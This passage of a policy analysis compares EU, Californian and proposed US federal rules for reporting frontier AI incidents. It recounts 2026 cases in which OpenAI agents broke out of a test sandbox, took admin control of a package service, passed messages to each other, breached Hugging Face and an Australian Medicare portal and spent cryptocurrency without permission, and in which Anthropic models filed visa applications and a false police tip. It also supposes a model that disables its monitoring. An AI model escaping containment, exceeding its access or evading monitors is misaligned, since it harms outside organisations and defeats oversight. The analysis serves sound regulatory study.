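Developers must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and give technical information to companies that build products on their models. The AI Office supplies a template for the summary, but Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes the disclosures as vague. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

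### Notice at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets this threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers allocate compute in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends.

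The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risks on its own initiative, either because the developer failed to report it or because it meets other criteria. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

This notice requirement partly solves Kwon and Casper's circular problem, in which officials need facts about a model before they can demand those facts. Unlike California's officials, the AI Office should know about every model above 10^25 operations that a company plans to sell in Europe. But the notice is due only once per model, so officials would not automatically hear that the company had doubled the size of the training run or finished it early.

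### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Developers of these models have four more duties under *Article 55*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU; protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack; and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Only the incident-reporting duty requires them to send anything to the AI Office.

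The act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This is much broader than California's list. A single serious injury or a case of discrimination could qualify. But the harm must have happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

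"Undue delay" has no numerical definition. The Commission has published a reporting template. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI.

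### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the dates and deadlines missing from the act are in a voluntary code, published on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act.

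The transparency chapter turns Annex XI into a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Officials still have to request their items. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release, so officials can see what a company wrote before it updated the form.

The safety and security chapter goes further, because signatories agree to send documents without waiting for a request. They first send a framework describing how they manage systemic risk. According to the law firm BCLP, they must reassess this framework at least every 12 months. By the time they release each model, they also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on it.

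The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the contents of that report. The developer must describe the model, the risks it looked for, its test results and safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is one of the few provisions in force anywhere that directly concern AI research automation, though it requires a description and sets no unit of measurement.

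A developer must update the report when it has reason to think its safety argument no longer holds, for example after giving the model new tools or after a serious incident. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the new version.

A developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. This is the closest European counterpart to a periodic filing. A developer can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as another that it has already assessed. Each model also has its own six-month cycle, so unlike bank call reports, the updates don't give officials figures from every company for the same date.

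The code sets four deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

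The deadline for reporting security breaches applies even if nobody is hurt, so it covers thefts of model weights that California's law leaves out. Developers have longer to report a death than a security breach, perhaps because a breach can still be spreading.

Until the developer resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses, so officials learn about near misses only when they are connected to a reported incident. Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

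The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models have systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter and must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules another way. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list.

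Companies that have not signed the code still have to obey the act. But Meta, a non-signatory, has no express duty to send a model report every six months, and could argue that its own interpretation of "undue delay" is as valid as the code's. The Commission has tried to discourage companies from staying outside the code. In its guidelines, it warns that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

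### One model from plan to incident

A hypothetical developer has signed the code and given the AI Office its framework. On January 11, its managers approve a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, which will start on March 1 and last 100 days. They intend to sell the model in Europe.

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives | What it gets only by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Managers approve the run | Notice by January 25 that the model will exceed 10^25 operations | Security arrangements, training data, schedule |
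| June 8 | Training ends and staff start using the model | Nothing | Early test results, details of the internal use |
| September 1 | Public release | Model report | The full technical file, including energy use; raw test results |
| November 15 | Release of an upgrade with new tools | Updated model report, within five business days of its completion | The revised technical file |
| January 10 | The company learns that the model broke into another firm's database | First report by January 15, an update by February 12 | Activity logs, internal messages |
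| March 1 | The company resolves the incident | Final report by April 30 | Evidence behind the company's account of the cause |

At 5 × 10^23 operations a day, the model passes the threshold on March 20, nearly eight weeks after the first notice is due. If the company could plausibly say it hadn't known the size of the run in advance, it could wait until April 3 to give notice.

After that, the AI Office might hear nothing for more than seven months. The company uses the model internally for the last 12 weeks of that period. Officials know the model exists, but they have to think to ask about it. A quarterly form with a question about internal use would have produced an answer in July.

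The company also chooses the release date. If it kept the model for its own researchers, it might never have to submit a model report. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap by explaining that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But the act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so a company whose researchers use the model only in San Francisco could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

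The next six-month update is due in mid-May, counting from the November one, unless the January break-in requires one sooner. If nothing arrives, the company may have concluded that the model hasn't changed, or it may have missed the deadline. Officials could distinguish the two if companies had to file a nil return when they had no changes to report.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU system relies heavily on the AI Office requesting information, so the Office's powers matter more than a filing deadline would. Christoph describes three powers, in order of severity. The first is to request the documentation that developers keep. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the Office can also request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, so Annex XI doesn't limit what it can ask for.

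If the answers are insufficient, or if the act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Before it does, it can hold talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments legally binding.

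The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Cornelißen notes that developers also risk fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. Christoph puts the maximum for these at 1%, but Article 101 of the act applies the 3% maximum to them as well.

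The AI Office has sources of information besides the developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report a training run that never appeared in a notice. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations.

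Staffing is a weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, and Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A small staff is a bigger problem when officials have to write the questions than when developers file a standard form every quarter and software checks it.

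### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Companies whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

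*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. The requests were a little like the old bank calls for reports, since officials chose the date and questioned a whole group of companies at once. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the requests went mostly to developers with whom the Commission had no regular contact, and that it had already been in close dialogue with some of the others, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

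OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after their agents broke into other organizations in the summer, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

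The only publicly known formal use of the new powers has been to request information. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, but it is not clear that the AI Office had to compel either company to give access.

Incident reports have also begun to arrive. OpenAI notified EU authorities that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says OpenAI filed a report about agents that took control of a website. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv notes that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has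 to report it.

### Does the act cover models in testing?

Constantin also reports a more basic objection from lawyers, who say the AI Office has no authority over testing because the act exempts research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, the developer can argue that the act did not yet apply to it.

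The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is attacking another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the act covered nothing before release. But that duty applies only to models that meet the act's definition, which leaves out those still in development.

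Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle the question. If the lawyers are right, a developer could notify the AI Office that it was about to train a very large model, then refuse to hand over any test records until it put the model on sale.

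## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test of the reporting rules

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU's reporting duties had taken effect in August 2025 and California's reporting law in January 2026, but the public learned of both breaches through other channels.

### The breach of Hugging Face

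In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, reached the internet and searched for material that would help them pass the test. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

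Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. A day later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

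OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. In mid-May, agents began using the package service to leave one another messages. By May 26 some had gained internet access through a flaw in the service, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7, but agents regained internet access the next day.

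Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's deception category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. It is debatable whether a test of hacking ability is also a test of deception. AEI concluded that the New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either.

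California has since pursued the case by other means. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

OpenAI notified EU authorities, though it is unclear when. If the code of practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the report was due by July 25, four days after the story became public. A report filed on that deadline would have been too late to give officials an early warning, but it could still have given them details that OpenAI hadn't published.

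### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but became public two months after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. The portal contained aggregate figures on health spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

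OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of what it described as billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator found out nine days after the email arrived.

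Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie, 2026). Albanese initially dated the breach to July 18, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026), but the tabled documents date it to June 19.

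| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | July 20 | September 10 |
| Government learns from OpenAI | EU authorities, date unclear | Services Australia on September 10; prime minister's office about September 19 |
| Publication | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI on July 21 | Prime minister on September 24, Australian time |

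OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay, because it would not have made OpenAI search its records sooner. If California's 15-day limit had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by August 15.

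A designated recipient might also have saved the Australian government some time. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach on July 24, so at least one part of the government was already following OpenAI's agents closely. A report sent to the directorate would probably have received more attention than an email to a public inbox.

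### What a quarterly count would have shown

OpenAI began publishing such cases regularly only after outsiders exposed one. In early September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The company acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misbehavior (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It published six more cases on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

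*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by October 16. They dated from January to October 6, with most in May or June. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September.

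If OpenAI had been required to file a quarterly report counting incidents and near misses, due 30 days after the quarter ends like a bank's call report, its report for April to June would have been due on July 30. That report should have included the unauthorized internet access in May and the network scanning in June, because staff knew about both. But the agents broke into Hugging Face more than two weeks before the deadline.

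The July report would also have been badly incomplete. OpenAI hadn't yet found the Medicare breach. Of the four June cases it added to its page in mid-October, it learned of three only in August or September. These would have appeared as corrections or in the next report, due on October 30, two weeks after OpenAI had voluntarily published all 19 cases. A quarterly count would therefore have been slower than the disclosures OpenAI made under public pressure.

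The corrections would still have been informative. If the company had reported two or three events for April to June in July, then raised the count above ten by October, officials would have learned that it was finding problems months late. Banks' corrections after examinations are useful for the same reason. But officials could have seen the delay only if the form required both the date of each event and the date the company discovered it.

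Officials would also need to know how much of its agents' activity each company had monitored, because a company that reviewed nothing could report zero incidents and look safer than one that had checked. OpenAI's total rose partly because it reviewed old runs, and it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

Quarterly filings would have been most useful for learning about the companies that had disclosed nothing. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed none, which could mean that they had none, hadn't looked for any or preferred not to say. A quarterly form would have required each of them to report its number of containment failures by July 30, even if that number was zero.

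### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organization GovAI published a brief on September 18 about fixing the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed. GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that independent parties investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. The table tests GovAI's seven recommendations against both breaches.

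| Recommendation | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report near misses | Could have alerted officials in early June, if OpenAI had recognized the May internet access as a near miss | No help until OpenAI found the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Essential, because the agents escaped from an evaluation | Essential, because the agent was internal |
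| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Could examine how OpenAI handled the warnings | Could explain the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Could have identified OpenAI before July 20 | Could have identified OpenAI in June, but only if Services Australia had noticed the intrusion |
| Specify which data companies must keep | Less important, because both companies could reconstruct much of what happened | Important, because OpenAI found the breach by searching old records |
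| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Probably little effect, since OpenAI published within about a day of making the connection | Might have shortened the 29 days, if legal worries caused them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons | Could have challenged the decision to resume hacking tests on July 7 | Might have prevented the breach, if an earlier case had led OpenAI to restrict internet access |

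The most important change is to extend the rules to training, evaluation and internal use. Without it, a company could argue that neither breach was reportable, however low the threshold for harm. Lowering that threshold is almost as important in California, where neither breach would otherwise meet the requirement of death or injury.

The Hugging Face case also supports independent investigation. OpenAI arranged an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. But Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew. The review therefore did not address why hacking tests continued after the alert on June 27 and resumed on July 7, which is what regulators would most want to know. OpenAI has published the dates of these decisions and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered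 an earlier response, but a company's account of its own mistakes does not adequately replace an independent one.

The case for legal protection is less clear. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August and California sued it in November, so other companies might decide to write less. But generous protection could prevent the state from holding a company responsible for damage to others. GovAI recommends a pilot, which seems sensible because neither breach shows whether fear of lawsuits delayed anything.

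Follow-up by officials might have been the most effective remedy. After these incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. If it had done this effectively after noticing unauthorized access in May, it would probably have prevented the Medicare breach and made the Hugging Face breach much harder. An official who received a report in early June could have asked what the company was doing about internet access.

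### Would near-miss reports flood an agency?

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports giving the government more information. It cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, that the known incidents may be only "the tip of the iceberg", because companies face pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders but can keep secret those that stay within their own systems.

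The main argument against collecting near misses is that there are too many of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on evidence from hospitals, where 82% of recorded safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1% caused a serious one. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency that required a report on every near miss might spend most of its time on inconsequential events and overlook the few that mattered.

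At that ratio, a company with ten harmful incidents a year would file 3,000 near-miss reports, or about 12 every working day. If an official spent two hours on each, that company's reports alone would occupy more than three full-time employees. A well-funded agency could afford this, but the ratio for AI agents may be much higher. If one run in a million broke a rule, a company would have a thousand violations for every billion runs.

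The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry paper, emphasizes getting "actionable information" to the right people in time. That is a reasonable aim, but it is often hard to tell beforehand which information is actionable. In May, an OpenAI agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. An official reading a report of this would probably have put it aside. Yet agents later used similar messages to share stolen credentials and coordinate their work. OpenAI's own staff had far more context in June and still decided the test could continue.

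A rule that leaves companies to judge how serious a near miss was would therefore have failed here. Lawmakers could instead use factual triggers, such as an agent reaching the internet without authorization, gaining administrator control of a system or entering another organization's network. The internet access that OpenAI's team noticed around May 26 would qualify, though the note about the missing file would not. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due around June 10, nine days before the Medicare breach and a month before the one at Hugging Face.

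Companies could report less serious events only as counts by type in a periodic filing. Officials could then notice if, say, attempts to escape from sandboxes had tripled in a quarter, and ask for details. This would keep the number of documents manageable, although the counts would still depend on each company's monitoring and on companies classifying events the same way.

### The White House demand of October 2026

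On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, announced that reporting incidents was "not optional". In its statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the task force told all companies developing AI systems to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with law enforcement.

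The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

Administration officials described the requirement as mandatory, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the requirement's legal force is doubtful. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers and calls reporting "a critical national security obligation", but it cites no law. It also doesn't define an incident, specify what a report must contain or set a penalty for not filing one.

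Taken literally, the demand covers both of OpenAI's breaches, since it makes no exception for evaluations or unreleased models. It also covers every trivial incident, because it has no threshold. "Immediately" is hard to apply without a rule for when the time to report begins. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and contacted the State Department about the visa applications on October 8. The statement warns that the government will not tolerate "delayed notification", but it sets no deadline for judging whether Anthropic was late.

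## The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would bring a version of California's quarterly summary into federal law. Obernolte had objected in 2024 to the use of the Defense Production Act for AI, and the bill would give the Commerce Department its own legal basis for collecting reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. Its other main author is Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

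Under the proposed Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### Who would report, and how often

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the usual training threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two financial tests, revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion, and as a very large one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

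| Report | Who it covers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule | Under Secretary |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary; the police for 24-hour reports |
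| Registration | Large developers | Every year, and when the details change | Under Secretary, who publishes a list |
| Compliance audit by an outside firm | Large developers | Every year | The public and officials, with redactions |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | At least every six months | Under Secretary and the developer; the public, with redactions |

A very large developer would account for at least ten scheduled documents a year: four summaries, a registration, an audit, two verifiers' assessments and the company's two responses to them.

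A company that earned $20 million a year and spent $400 million a year would count as large, although its revenue would be far below California's threshold of $500 million. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a startup with no sales would not have to file the quarterly summary, however much it spent. The same is true in California. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

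Under California's law, officials may not know which companies owe them a summary, a basic problem that registration would solve. A large developer could not legally train or run a frontier model without a current registration. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would have to name only owners of 50% or more, perhaps because securities law already makes its large shareholders identify themselves. The fine for failing to register, or for registering with false information, would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

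### Changes to California's quarterly summary

California requires a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, while the federal bill requires a summary of "an assessment" at least every three months. The federal wording arguably requires a company to make an assessment each quarter, so officials could treat a failure to send a summary as a violation.

A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would have to approve a different schedule and could require all companies to report for the same quarters.

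The Under Secretary could also prescribe formats for the reports. This is the closest the bill comes to a call report, because a standard format could make companies' answers comparable. However, the power is optional and may not extend to choosing the questions. The bill expressly allows the Under Secretary to require additional information in incident reports by regulation, but it has no such provision for the quarterly summary. A developer could therefore argue that officials may prescribe the summary's layout but may not require it to include, for example, the share of the developer's compute that goes to AI research.

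The bill requires the Under Secretary to review developers' reports, apparently including their confidential summaries, whereas California requires its emergency office to review incident reports but not summaries. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of report from the federal government. California's attorney general could then compare a company's summary with its public statements, and sue if the company had broken the federal law.

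The bill also sets a lower threshold for incidents. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that break out of a sandbox and into another company's systems seem to qualify. In the Hugging Face case, the 72 hours would then have run from July 20, when OpenAI linked the breach to its agents, to July 23. If the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed around May 26 also counted, the company would have had to report it by about May 29, three weeks before its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

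Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a summary that arrived 30 days late could cost a company $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also act on the reports by suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A company that defied such an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. California's emergency office has no comparable power, though Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that supervisors don't always use their powers promptly.

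### The ban on false statements doesn't cover the summary

The bill forbids a developer from knowingly making inaccurate or misleading statements "in a report under subsection (d)", which covers the public transparency report that accompanies a new model. The ban doesn't apply to the quarterly summary, which is in subsection (g), or to incident reports.

The ban on false statements in the transparency report doesn't cover the quarterly summary. This looks like an oversight, because the bill has separate provisions against false information in a company's registration, in its responses to verifiers and in the verifiers' own reports. False claims would be harder to detect in the quarterly summary than in the transparency report. Outsiders can test many of the transparency report's claims by using the model, but only the company and a few government offices would see the quarterly summary, which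 covers models that outsiders can't use.

Suppose a company's tests show that an internal model disabled its monitoring software in three of 40 trials, and the company reports that the tests "raised no significant concerns". If the company published that sentence in a transparency report, the government could seek a fine of up to $1 million a day. If the sentence appeared in a quarterly summary instead, the government would have to argue that a misleading summary does not count as a summary of the assessment, or bring a criminal case. A general federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the lie was deliberate and material.

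California's ban covers more than one kind of report. The federal bill could displace it, leaving the summary less protected than it is now. Congress could fix this by extending the ban to subsections (g) and (h). It could also require a named officer to sign each summary, as a bank's chief financial officer signs a call report.

Employees are the most likely to know that a summary is false. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a slight overstatement, since the bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who knew only that a summary had left out three failed trials would have no incident to report.

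### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The yearly audit would test whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. As in Illinois, a developer with a vague framework could pass easily, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

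Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough, including for internal use. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have two weeks to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and a month to respond to the government. If the verifier later decided that its report was no longer valid, it would have seven days to notify the company and the government.

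Fathom, which welcomed the bill as the first federal blueprint for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also help the least demanding verifier win customers, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks reported more losses under stricter examiners, so the choice of verifier could matter a lot. The bill tries to protect standards by allowing the Under Secretary to revoke licenses and order extra assessments.

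Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions whether private assessors are necessary. Governments tend to use them when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. However, the government would still have to hire people with rare skills, whom AI companies can pay far more. Khan made this argument about OpenAI's proposals, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act.

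### Replacing the state laws

The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't target developers.

Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, argued that the bill would provide clear, uniform standards instead of different rules in each state (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Trade groups also want a single set of rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A developer that now faces different deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York would have only one deadline.

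The timing is harder to defend. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the limits on state law would apply at once, because the bill sets no later date for them. The Under Secretary would have until August 28 to create the channels for incident reports and quarterly summaries, so for up to six months a developer might owe neither to anyone in the United States. Developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Verification would start later still, since very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable organization got its license.

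Khan warned of this kind of gap in June. The simple remedy is to keep each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

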